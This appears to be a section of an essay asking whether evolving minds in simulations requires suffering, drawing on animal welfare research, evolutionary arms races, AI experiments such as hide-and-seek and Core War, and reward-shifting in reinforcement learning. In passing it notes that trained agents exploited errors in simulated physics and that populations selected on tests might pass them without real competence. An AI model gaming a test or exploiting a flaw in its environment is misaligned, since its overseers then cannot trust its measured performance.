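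*Core Concepts* (2023), by Wild Animal Initiative, a group that promotes research on wild animal welfare, still treats most of the facts needed to answer this question as unresolved. These include the age at which young animals become sentient, what animals experience at each stage of life, and how often they experience it.

### What carries over to a simulation?

Simulated populations cannot grow forever because computers have limited memory. Over the long run, deaths must therefore match births, as in nature. If each simulated frog has 1,000 young, 998 will die early whatever else the programmer decides.

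But the programmer doesn't have to model all 1,000 eggs. The program could draw a random number to decide how many survive to one month, and create only those. If 20 did, 18 would die early and each survivor's life would need to be worth only 9, not 499. This would work for a study of how adult frogs find mates, but not for one of how tadpoles evolved to escape from fish, because the researcher would need to see which tadpoles escaped and why. High early mortality therefore carries over only to simulations that include large broods of sentient young.

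Simulated young might also be more sentient than real ones. A fish embryo develops its nervous system gradually, and many embryos die before they could feel anything. Polyworld's organisms have a working neural network from birth. If a future simulation also gave newborns complete brains, all of the early deaths could involve sentient animals, and we could no longer discount nine-tenths of them on the grounds that they might feel nothing.

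The argument that feelings use up resources applies to simulated animals only if their feelings do so too. In Polyworld, organisms use energy when their neural networks are active, so in principle selection could favour milder pain in animals that usually fail. In other programs, network activity might use no energy. Selection would then not limit pain to save energy, and the most hopeful results in Groff and Ng's model would no longer apply. If pleasure and pain both rose to the same maximum, there would be 499 units of suffering for each unit of enjoyment in the frog example.

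Veit's reasons for optimism also apply to simulated animals if they make decisions as real ones do. Adults that weigh hunger against danger by how each option feels should also feel pleasure. A simulation built to study what kills tadpoles, for example, might stop once most of them had died, and so leave out later life, when most of that happiness occurs.

Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, worries that virtual ecosystems could contain predation and disease like those on Earth, but a program contains no disease or weather unless someone includes them or they evolve. A study of immune systems would need disease, and a study of ice ages would need weather, but a study of tool use might need neither. Leaving them out would not reduce the number of early deaths, however. If disease would have killed 300 of the 998 young frogs, those 300 would have to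 die of something else unless the mothers had fewer young. Leaving out disease would then help only if the other deaths were less painful.

Parasites are harder to rule out because they can evolve even if no one designs them, as they did in Tierra. Those parasites did little harm to their hosts, but parasites in a world of simulated bodies might eat living flesh. Starvation and predation are the hardest to remove from a world without a fitness function, because selection there works largely through them.

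## Does evolving general intelligence require predation, scarcity and arms races?

The evidence doesn't support the claim that general intelligence (the ability to learn and to solve many different kinds of problem) can evolve only among animals that hunt and starve. If that claim were true, nobody could evolve such minds on a computer without including those harms. Evolution does seem to need problems that keep getting harder, and rivals are a good source of them, but rivals don't have to kill or eat the losers. The evidence is all indirect, because no experiment has evolved general intelligence, with or without predators.

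### How rivals raise the difficulty

A fixed problem stops driving evolution once a population has solved it. Suppose foxes run at 40 kilometres an hour. A hare that runs at 41 escapes, and its descendants spread until nearly all hares run at 41. Extra speed then brings a hare no benefit. But the foxes now go hungry, so a fox that runs at 42 leaves more young than the others. As its descendants spread, hares benefit from extra speed again.

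Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in a 1979 paper that the two sides in such arms races have unequal stakes. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, while a hare that loses dies, so selection acts more strongly on the hares.

Leigh Van Valen had proposed a more general version in 1973. He found that groups of species that had existed for a long time were about as likely to go extinct as new ones. If species were adapting to a fixed world, the older groups should have been safer. Van Valen suggested that they weren't because a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also improving. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

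An arms race between foxes and hares may produce only speed. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates became clever by competing with members of their own group, and Richard Byrne, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar later developed similar ideas. This kind of arms race selects directly for thinking, because an ape that can predict its neighbours' behaviour can deceive them or form alliances against them, and the neighbours then need to be clever enough to recognise what it is doing.

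Arms races can't be enough to produce intelligence, because they are common and intelligence is rare. Trees, for example, compete for light by growing taller. Tierra's hosts and parasites also had an arms race, but they remained programs of a few dozen instructions. It is harder to say whether intelligence can evolve without an arms race.

### What made the human brain grow?

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tested the social explanation with a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, and she uses these skills to get more energy. The model includes four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner varied the share of each kind, let the pattern of growth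 evolve, and looked for the mixture that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies:

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit | Usual effect of a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | about 60% | Larger brains |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | about 30% | Smaller brains, because each can rely on the other's skills |
| Between individuals | Outwitting one rival | about 0% | Larger or smaller brains, but not human-sized brains and bodies together |
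| Between groups | Two partners against two rivals | about 10% | Smaller brains in most versions |

With this mixture, the evolved adult brain weighed 1.28 kilograms, compared with about 1.3 in real women. Arms races in brain size started under some other mixtures but didn't last. When everyone's rivals had large brains, energy became so hard to get that growing a large brain was no longer an advantage, and the females evolved to breed early instead. Brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed.

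For brains to reach human size, learning also had to remain worthwhile as skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible, since a young person who can learn from a whole community takes longer to run out of useful things to learn.

The result counts against the idea that competition between individuals drove human brain growth, but González-Forero and Gardner found the percentages by searching for values that gave the right sizes, not by measuring how our ancestors lived. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) say they know of few data to test the percentages against. They also show that the model takes an unrealistic route to some earlier species. For example, brain size swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram on the way to *Homo habilis*. The model also leaves out much of what the social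 theories are about, such as managing relationships and manipulating information.

More important for the question of predation, the model gives every female the same chance of dying at each age, however skilled she is. Competition for resources lowers her fertility but doesn't affect her survival. Since intelligence can't help her escape predators, the model can't show whether predation helped to make humans intelligent. But it does show that human-sized brains can evolve, at least in theory, when less successful females have fewer young but don't die sooner.

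*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a later version of the model, in which selection acts directly only on the number of mature egg follicles. Brains still grow larger because, when food is hard to get and learning continues to bring benefits, the patterns of growth that produce more follicles also produce larger brains. If this is right, our brains could have tripled in size without any direct selection for brain size.

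### Primates, octopuses and crows

Biologists also compare living species to see whether those with larger brains tend to have a particular diet or live in larger groups. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, and found some evidence that social life was too. In carnivores, the most notable factor was home range size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

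The answer also depends on which part of the brain researchers measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* tested 11 features of primate life. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, was related to the size of the whole brain and of both prefrontal regions. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, was related to the size of one of these regions about as strongly as travel distance was, but was not significantly related to the size of the other.

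None of these correlations shows what caused what. Large groups might favour large brains, or large brains might make it possible to live in large groups. The correlation with fruit-eating is ambiguous in the same way, as *Diet drove brain and dental morphological coevolution in strepsirrhine primates* points out. The need to remember where fruit ripens may select for a better brain, or fruit may provide the energy to run one, in which case abundance matters more than scarcity.

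Brain size is also only a stand-in for intelligence. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel et al., 2013) tested cognitive abilities directly in 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. Six species is a small sample, but the result suggests that social rivalry might produce social skill without improving general intelligence.

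Octopuses are the best evidence that evolving intelligence doesn't require social competition. Most octopuses and their relatives live largely alone, breed once and die young, yet they have large brains. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) recorded their prediction before running the analysis that brains would be larger in complex habitats rich in calories. The data fitted this, with brain size related to living in shallow water and on the seafloor. Again, scarcity doesn't seem to help. But octopuses are soft-bodied hunters that many other animals eat, so they don't show that intelligence can evolve without predation.

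A little evidence from crows and monkeys suggests that tool use may develop more easily where there are fewer predators. The New Caledonian crow uses sticks to reach larvae, and Uomini and Hunt (2017), in *A new tool-using bird to crow about*, describe how researchers found a similar skill in the last surviving Hawaiian crows, all of them captive. *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* suggests that captive crows may be more likely to develop tool use because they have no predators to watch for and people bring them food. *Habitual stone-tool-aided extractive foraging in white-faced capuchins, Cebus capucinus* suggests that wild monkeys can crack food open with stones more safely where predators are rare, because the work is loud and takes concentration. However, fewer predators can mean more competition for food.

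These observations show when animals use an ability but not how it evolved, since the ancestors of captive crows lived among hawks. Tool use is also an imperfect sign of general intelligence because part of the skill seems to be inherited. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that both crow species develop basic stick use even when they grow up without a tool-using adult to copy.

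### Hide-and-seek

Computer experiments let researchers change the conditions, which biologists studying the past cannot do. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's best-known experiment of this kind, in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40 percent of them. Nothing in the score rewarded using objects.

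The two sides went through six stages:

| Total games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
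| Later | Hiders lock every loose box before building |

Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, and the fifth relied on a quirk of the simulation that let agents move a box while standing on it.

The agents in this arms race all used the same network and learned by gradient-based reinforcement learning rather than evolution. They faced no predation or hunger, and a seeker that lost got a low score and played again. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rivals create harder problems, but shows that they can do so without dying.

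The hide-and-seek experiment also shows that an arms race may achieve little. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game has a limited range of strategies and that the agents would probably not go beyond these six stages. They then gave the trained agents five other tasks, such as remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better than both comparison groups on three tasks, but not on the other two. Most of what they had learned in some 90 billion steps of play was useful only for hide-and-seek.

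### Programs that fight

Recent experiments use language models to run arms races between programs. In Foundation Model Self-Play, a 2025 project by Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, language models wrote competing strategies for games, including one in which a pursuer chases an evader. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues studied these arms races more closely in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another.

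A program scores points by surviving and by eliminating its opponents. A battle between two programs awards 2 points at a steady rate, split equally among the programs still running. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 programs written by people. Together these specialists beat or tied with 283 of the 294, but evolving against one fixed opponent had given each a narrow skill, and the average specialist beat or tied with only 28 percent. In the main experiment, each new program had to beat the previous champions, and over successive rounds the champions did better against human-written programs that they had not been evolved against. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though the effect was weak and their code stayed different.

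Rivalry didn't always lead to progress. When each program had to beat only the latest champion, the runs contained many cycles in which program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Adding up to ten past champions as opponents, stored as copies that no longer evolved, reduced the number of these cycles by 77 percent. An engineer may therefore be able to keep up the competitive pressure with a collection of old opponents instead of an evolving population of predators.

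Even in a contest designed to produce winners, evolution worked better when very different programs didn't have to compete with one another. The system sorted programs by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best program of each type. When Kumar and colleagues made all the programs compete for a single place, performance fell.

### Progress without a winner

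Some methods go further and stop rewarding success at the task. In novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, a candidate reproduces if it behaves differently from the others. Suppose simulated robots have to find their way out of a maze. The program records where each robot ends up and measures the average distance from that point to the nearest endpoints of other robots, past and present. Robots that end up somewhere unusual have the most offspring.

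Novelty search helps when the obvious route leads to a dead end. If the dead end is close to the exit, a fitness function that rewards closeness to the exit will fill the population with robots stuck there. Novelty search soon stops rewarding those robots because so many others have reached the same place. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, it found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness found it in 3. The robots still competed for places in the next generation under novelty search, but their scores didn't depend on how well they did the task.

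Minimal-criterion methods remove the ranking as well. In a 2017 system by Jonathan Brant and Stanley, a population of mazes evolves alongside one of robots. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. Robots that solve a maze quickly have no advantage over those that solve it slowly. When a population is full, the program removes its oldest members. The mazes became more complicated and the robots kept solving them, although neither side gained anything by defeating the other. POET applies a similar test when it rejects courses that are too easy or too hard.

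These methods are weaker when situations can differ in too many ways. Baker and colleagues trained some agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted as new. When rotation and speed counted too, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because they could find novelty without doing anything interesting. Someone therefore had to choose which differences counted. The hide-and-seek agents didn't need this guidance, because an opponent responds only to differences that affect the game.

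None of these experiments produced anything close to general intelligence. Novelty search solved mazes, as did Brant and Stanley's system, and the best Core War programs were good only at that game. Bejjani and colleagues' large simulated ecosystems produced foraging and predation. Language models have much broader abilities and were developed without an arms race between digital animals, although they learned from text written by people, whose own evolution involved many arms races.

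### Nature as a breeder of intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence because it selects for whatever helps organisms leave descendants. A cleverer brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature. In a very deadly environment, an animal may die before the benefits of its learning outweigh these disadvantages.

Suppose one animal gathers 1 unit of food a day from birth, while another spends 30 days learning, gathers nothing during that time, and then gathers 2 units a day. If both have a 1 percent chance of dying each day, the learner gathers on average 48 percent more food over its life. At 5 percent, it gathers 57 percent less, because only about one learner in five survives the training. The learner gathers more only if the daily risk of death is below about 2.3 percent.

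This calculation assumes that learning doesn't help the animal survive. Suppose instead that the daily risk of death is 5 percent, but falls to 1 percent for a trained learner because it can avoid most predators. The learner gathers about 43 units over its life, on average, compared with 20 for an animal that never learns. Predation can therefore favour intelligence when clever animals can escape it, but unavoidable deaths make intelligence less valuable. Octopuses fit this account if their cleverness helps them hide and hunt well enough to make up for their short lives.

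Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for instance, evolve against each other in a Red Queen race. Mutations that reliably kill their carriers also keep recurring, and evolution can get stuck with a design that small changes can't improve. An engineer could leave out the parasites, screen out the lethal mutations and give the population steadily harder intelligence tests.

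Selecting for intelligence with written tests may be harder than Shulman and Bostrom imply. The Core War specialists did well against the opponents they had evolved to beat and badly against most others, and Baker and colleagues' agents exploited errors in the simulated physics. A population evolving to pass written tests could likewise become good at the tests without becoming generally intelligent. Rivals help because they change when the population finds a trick. But rivals only have to be good opponents, and nobody has shown that they also need to cause disease or starvation.

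### Competition, scarcity and killing

Discussions of the "struggle for existence" often treat three different things as one. Organisms compete when one's success reduces another's. Resources are scarce when there isn't enough for everyone. Killing is one organism ending another's life. Different systems combine these in different ways:

| System | Competition | Scarcity | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
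| Hide-and-seek | Teams have opposite scores | No food or energy to run out of | None |
| Digital Red Queen | Programs fight for control of a computer | One place for each type of program | Programs crash their rivals |
| Novelty search | For unusual behaviour | Limited places in each generation | None, though the program discards candidates |
| Brant and Stanley's mazes | No ranking | Limited places | None, though the program removes the oldest |
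| Human brain model | About 10% of challenges, between groups | Getting energy takes skill | None, and skill doesn't affect survival |
| Polyworld | For food and mates | Organisms can starve | Organisms can fight to the death |

Every system here that evolves a population has some scarcity, because not every candidate can have descendants. But a shortage of places in the next generation is very different from a shortage of food. A program can feed every organism well throughout its life and still let only some reproduce.

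A contest can also have a loser without involving injury or death. In hide-and-seek, a hider that gets found has lost in the same sense as a chess player who is checkmated. Whether losing would have to hurt is a separate question.

An engineer who wants intelligent agents can therefore try rivals that don't kill, stored opponents and harder tests before resorting to predators. A biologist who wants to know whether being hunted made octopuses clever has less freedom, because she has to compare worlds where they are hunted with worlds where they aren't.

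## How much suffering does selection itself require?

Selection requires some organisms to have more offspring than others, but it doesn't require any of them to suffer. Suffering arises if organisms use bad feelings to learn and to decide what to do. Even then, it may be enough for some states to feel better than others, and a range of pleasant feelings could in theory provide that. Whether this would work depends on what makes a feeling bad.

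### Selection without deaths

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, which assumes that offspring inherit a trait exactly, it is:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is an organism's value for some trait, such as foraging skill, w is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average number of offspring. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when organisms with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.

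Suppose a program scores 1,000 organisms on foraging and makes five copies of each of the best 200. The other 800 have no offspring but live on in comfort. If the 200 average 70 points and the 800 average 45, the whole population averages 50. Each organism has one offspring on average, so w̄ is 1. The average of w × z is 200 × 5 × 70 / 1,000, or 70. The covariance is therefore 70 − 50 = 20, and the next generation averages 70 points.

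The next generation would be the same whether the program deleted the 800 at once or left them to starve for a week, because only their number of offspring appears in the equation. On a simulated planet without a fitness function, a tadpole that starves has a w of 0, and so does a frog that lives contentedly to old age without mating.

Keeping the 800 alive takes computing power, though. If the program starts a new generation every day and each organism lives for 30 days, 30,000 organisms will be alive at once instead of 1,000.

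A designer could also let every organism reproduce a little. If the best 200 had two offspring each and the rest averaged 0.75 regardless of their scores, the population would stay at 1,000, but its average score would rise by only 5 points. At that rate, it would take about four generations, and so four times as many lives, to match one generation of the stricter scheme. If the organisms' lives are bad for some other reason, gentler selection could cause more suffering in total.

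### What is pain for?

Natural selection, like an evolution strategy, gets feedback only from the outcome of a whole life. *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may be able to turn sensory information into signals that guide learning within a lifetime. Pain is plausibly one of these signals. A hare that burns its foot can learn at once to avoid fire.

People born unable to feel pain show how useful it is. They often bite their tongues, burn themselves and damage their joints without noticing, even though other people can warn them about the dangers.

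An experiment on hermit crabs fits Veit's point that feelings help an animal compare its options. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that crabs given a small electric shock were more likely to abandon their shells if the shells were of a kind they liked less. A simple reflex wouldn't depend on the kind of shell. The result suggests that the crabs weighed the shock against the value of the shell, though it doesn't prove that they felt anything.

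Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the capacity for pleasure and pain must itself evolve. Nothing in the physical world marks sugar as good or fire as bad. An animal has to inherit some mechanism, which they call a motivation system, for judging how its actions affect its chances of reproducing. The animal can learn some of the standards it judges by, but only by using other standards to judge what it learns, so at least one has to be innate.

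They simulated solitary agents in worlds with sixteen possible states. In one world, each state is a string of four binary digits, and each of the four actions flips one digit. A state with two 1s adds a point to the agent's fitness, a state with three or four subtracts a point, and the others have no effect. Since every action changes a digit, no agent can stay in a good state. The best strategy is to alternate between states with two 1s and states with one 1, which earns a point every other step.

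In some of these worlds, agents evolved motivation systems accurate enough to teach them better behaviour. These systems also contained systematic distortions, which often improved the behaviour further. Evolved feelings may therefore be useful without accurately reflecting what is at stake.

Fear is a likely example in animals, as the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues with his smoke detector principle. Suppose that running away lowers a hare's fitness by 1 unit, and failing to run when a fox is there lowers it by 100. The hare should run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 percent. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Selection can therefore favour animals that are afraid much more often than they are in danger.

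### Organisms that evolve their own values

In a well-known simulation from 1991, organisms evolved their own standards of good and bad. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, wanted to know whether an organism could learn with only natural selection as feedback. They gave each organism two neural networks. The action network chose the organism's moves, and the evaluation network turned what the organism sensed, including its own health and energy, into a number for how good its situation was.

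The organism inherits both networks, but only the action network changes during its life. After each move, the organism compares its new evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation has risen, the program makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if it has fallen, less likely. An organism that inherited a high evaluation of carnivores would learn to approach them, and its family would probably soon die out.

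Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone, but they didn't report many of their settings or test the differences statistically. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of organism.

The simulated world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants, carnivores, walls, and trees where organisms can hide. An organism can store up to 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 units per move, so it can survive about 333 moves without food if it starts with full energy. Each injury from a carnivore removes a tenth of an organism's full health. The simulation uses no fitness function to select parents, but an organism needs 60 units of energy to reproduce. If these organisms could feel, selection here would involve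 long periods of hunger and repeated injury.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried replacing the neural networks with short lists of weighted rules. They measured how many steps passed before the last organism in a population died, and stopped each trial at 2,000:

| What the organisms could do | Average survival with neural networks | Average survival with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
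| Learn only | 1,015 steps | 1,149 steps |
| Evolve only | 837 steps | 1,013 steps |

Combining evolution with learning worked best with both designs, as in the original study. Adding learning to evolution extended survival by about 240 to 260 steps, compared with about 60 to 130 for adding evolution to learning. Neural networks that evolved without learning did slightly worse than organisms that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Evolution may have had too little time, since most populations died out before the limit.

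Nothing in the experiment suggests that the organisms felt good or bad, and the learning rule depends only on how their evaluations change. Suppose an organism's evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when it finds a plant. If the program added 10 to all its evaluations, this one would rise from 10.4 to 10.6, and the organism would learn the same thing. In the rule-based version, only the direction of the change matters. An organism with evaluations between 9.98 and 10 would learn in the same way as one with evaluations between −10 and 10, provided that both ranked every situation in the same order.

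If these numbers were feelings, selection would affect which situations felt better than others, but the organisms could learn just as well if every feeling were mildly pleasant.

### Is intense pain worth the price?

Intensity probably matters more in real animals. Their nerves are noisy, so very small differences between feelings could get lost, and an animal with several urgent needs has to put one of them first. But feeling also burdens the animal, as Ng's model assumes. It requires brain tissue, and the animal has to combine signals from its senses, body and memory. Feeling should evolve and persist only where its benefits outweigh these burdens, a trade-off that has been called the "Sentience Bargain".

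The benefits of feeling are small for animals that die too young to use what they learn, or that have few choices in how to behave. This gives some reason to think that many tiny, short-lived animals feel nothing, which would greatly reduce the suffering in a simulated ecosystem. But basic feeling may require only a fairly simple brain. Insects have brain structures that combine information from different senses, support learning and help select actions, and some researchers think these could be enough for basic feeling.

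The same reasoning applies to the intensity of pain. Excruciating pain can make an injured animal flee, even if it must abandon food or a mate. A wide range of pain also helps an animal distinguish a scratch from a deep wound. But lasting pain can interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity. Evolution could also enable animals to distinguish more finely between mild feelings. If an animal can reliably tell 100 levels of discomfort apart, the top level can take priority over everything else without being agony.

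This alternative makes extreme suffering look less necessary, but selection may not remove suffering that serves no purpose. Two starving fish, one in mild pain and the other in agony, might both put finding food before everything else. If the agony harms a fish's chances of reproducing no more than the mild pain does, the two fish have the same expected number of offspring. The covariance in Price's equation is then zero, and agony can become more or less common by chance.

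Once an animal is certain to die soon, nothing it feels can affect whether its genes are passed on, unless its behaviour helps relatives. A mutation that dulled only this pain would therefore have no advantage. Selection could still reduce the pain indirectly if the genes behind it also caused harmful false alarms earlier in life. Otherwise, some of the worst suffering in nature may be of no use to the animals that experience it.

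Simulated organisms might lack the limits that biology places on pain, since a stronger penalty signal need not use more energy or weaken an immune system. If large penalties also made learning more reliable, evolution or training might favour them. The organisms could then suffer more intensely than the animals they were modelled on, if they feel these signals at all.

### Adding a constant to every reward

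Reinforcement learning provides a precise way to ask whether an agent needs negative signals. Suppose a task never ends and the agent receives a reward at every step. The value of its situation is the total of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

V = r₀ + g × r₁ + g² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and g is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, and a reward two steps later for 81 percent.

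Now add a constant c to every reward. The value rises by:

c + g × c + g² × c + … = c / (1 − g)

The increase is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy that was best before is still best.

For example, suppose g is 0.9 and an animal can stay in a cave, with a reward of −1 per step, or wander in the rain, with a reward of −3. Staying in the cave forever is worth −10 and wandering forever is worth −30. If we add 5 to every reward, the cave gives 4 per step and the rain gives 2, so their values become 40 and 20. Both values rise by 50, which is 5 / (1 − 0.9), and the cave is still better by 20. Tomasik gives a similar proof for an agent with a fixed lifetime of T steps, whose total reward rises by Tc whatever it does.

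The proof fails if the agent can influence when the rewards stop. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the exit, and nothing afterwards. Its best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, it gets 1 per step and wandering forever is worth 10, so it will never choose to leave. To restore the original policy, the designer would have to give it a reward of 20 after it leaves, to replace the extra 2 per step it would otherwise have kept receiving.

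Death creates the same problem. Tomasik points out that an agent given only negative rewards would try to die as soon as possible if it valued being dead at zero. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would make it try to live as long as possible. Since nearly every organism in a simulated ecosystem can die early, a designer can't assume that the simple proof applies.

The fact that animals try to stay alive doesn't show that selection must make life feel good on balance. An animal could stay alive because it dreads dying. If it valued the rest of its life at −10 and death at −100, it would still struggle to survive. Tomasik adds that simple agents have no concept of death at all.

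### Could evolved minds run on gradients of bliss?

David Pearce hopes that future minds will be motivated by differences between degrees of well-being, or "gradients of bliss". On this proposal, touching a flame would feel less wonderful than leaving it alone, and that difference would be enough to make you pull your hand away.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) applies the idea to a future AI that divides its research among many teams of programs. The programs could be designed so that each discovery brings a team either a small burst of pleasure or brief relief from constant discomfort. If both designs produced roughly the same research, someone who cared about the programs could choose the one that uses pleasure.

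An experiment with evolving agents gives the proposal some support. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), agents that learned from energy-based rewards lost interest in mating, presumably because mating used energy. Learning therefore worked against evolution. Adding a reward for mating that was always positive solved the problem without a penalty for not mating.

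But a positive reward may not be the same as a good feeling, since a minus sign inside a computer is only part of a pattern of 0s and 1s. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who argues that if shifting the rewards leaves a robot's behaviour unchanged, the robot will still yell for help when injured. It would then be odd to claim that the shift had abolished its pain.

A more specific objection is that feelings may depend on how rewards compare with expectations. Many learning programs use a prediction error:

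error = r + g × V(next) − V(now)

This is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted. Suppose we add c to every reward and the agent has learned the new values, which are all higher by c / (1 − g). The new error is:

(r + c) + g × [V(next) + c / (1 − g)] − [V(now) + c / (1 − g)]

The terms containing c cancel, which leaves the original error. At first the agent would have pleasant surprises, but these would stop once its predictions caught up. If valence is prediction error, a permanent increase in reward brings only temporary happiness.

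Dopamine seems to carry a signal like this. *Human preferences as RL critic values* describes experiments in which a red light comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. As the mouse learns the pattern, its dopamine system responds more and more to the light and stops responding to the pellet. If the dopamine signal were pleasure, a perfectly predictable paradise would feel neutral, and a missing pellet would feel disappointing.

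Tomasik replies that learning and liking are different processes. We know from experience that the main pleasure of a meal comes from eating it, even if the burst of dopamine comes earlier, when we anticipate it. This suggests that pleasure depends more on the reward than on the prediction error. If so, the objection doesn't refute Pearce's proposal, although the proposal still needs an explanation of which rewards feel good and which feel bad.

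Tomasik suggests that a bad experience is one that an agent tries to escape and to avoid in future. He uses this to explain why injury has to feel bad. If an agent got a reward for repairing an injury, it might hurt itself to collect the reward. But a designer could prevent this without negative rewards by giving the agent 10 per step when it is healthy, 4 when it is injured, and no bonus for the repair itself. The agent would then earn 6 less for each step it spent injured, so it would have no reason to hurt itself.

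An agent with these rewards would still try to get out of the injured state. Tomasik might say that it was therefore suffering, but that doesn't seem to follow. Trying to leave a state shows that an alternative seems better, but not that the state feels bad, just as someone can leave an enjoyable party for a better one.

Valence might also depend on the state of the body. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* discusses theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states. If hunger feels bad because an animal's energy is below its target, adding a constant to its rewards won't help. The animal would need more food or a lower target.

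The effect of adding a constant therefore depends on what valence is:

| What determines how an experience feels | Effect of adding a constant to every reward |
|---|---|
| The size of the reward | Every moment feels better |
| The difference between reward and expectation | Life feels better until the agent gets used to it |
| The gap between the body's state and its target | None, unless the gap also shrinks |
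| Whether the agent tries to escape or continue the experience | None, if its behaviour stays the same |

Pearce's proposal is harder to carry out in real brains, because pain may be more than a low level of pleasure. Tomasik cites evidence that humans have separate systems for seeking rewards and avoiding harm. In one model, dopamine mostly drives the first and serotonin opposes it. Neurons can't fire a negative number of times, so a brain may need a separate signal for bad outcomes. Someone who copied this arrangement would have to weaken the harm-avoiding system and then check that the animal still avoided danger.

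Even if the first generation in a simulation of evolution felt only degrees of pleasure, a mutation could restore pain. If its carriers avoided injuries better and had more offspring, pain would spread through the population. To prevent this, a designer would have to stop the part of the mind that produces these feelings from evolving, or ensure that pain gave no advantage.

### Adding up the suffering

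The expected suffering in a set of simulations is the product of five quantities:

expected suffering = R × N × D × p × b

R is the number of runs, N is the number of lives in each run, and D is the average length of a life in seconds. The probability that the organisms are sentient is p. If they are sentient, b is how bad an average second is for them after subtracting any happiness, so b is negative when their lives are good on balance.

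For example, a million runs with 10^33 lives of 10^5 seconds each would contain 10^44 organism-seconds, the same as Drescher's estimate. If there is a 1 percent chance that the organisms are sentient, and an average second of their lives is one hundredth as bad as a second of severe pain, the expected suffering would equal 10^40 seconds of severe pain. The figures for sentience and severity are only illustrative.

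Selection limits some of these quantities much more than others:

| Quantity | What selection requires | What the designer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One | How many to start and when to stop them |
| Lives per run | Enough for useful mutations to appear and spread | Population size and starting point |
| Length of life | Enough time for differences in success to appear | What happens to organisms after that |
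| Probability of sentience | Nothing, unless the trait under study depends on feeling | How detailed the minds are |
| Badness per second | Better and worse options, if organisms learn by evaluating them | Food, disease, manner of death and sometimes the rewards |

The designer has the least control when the organisms' minds evolve freely. In Ackley and Littman's world, the programmer decides how fast plants grow and how much damage a carnivore does, but inherited evaluation networks determine what counts as good or bad to each organism. A population that begins with very simple minds could also evolve more complex ones, which would make sentience more likely during the run.

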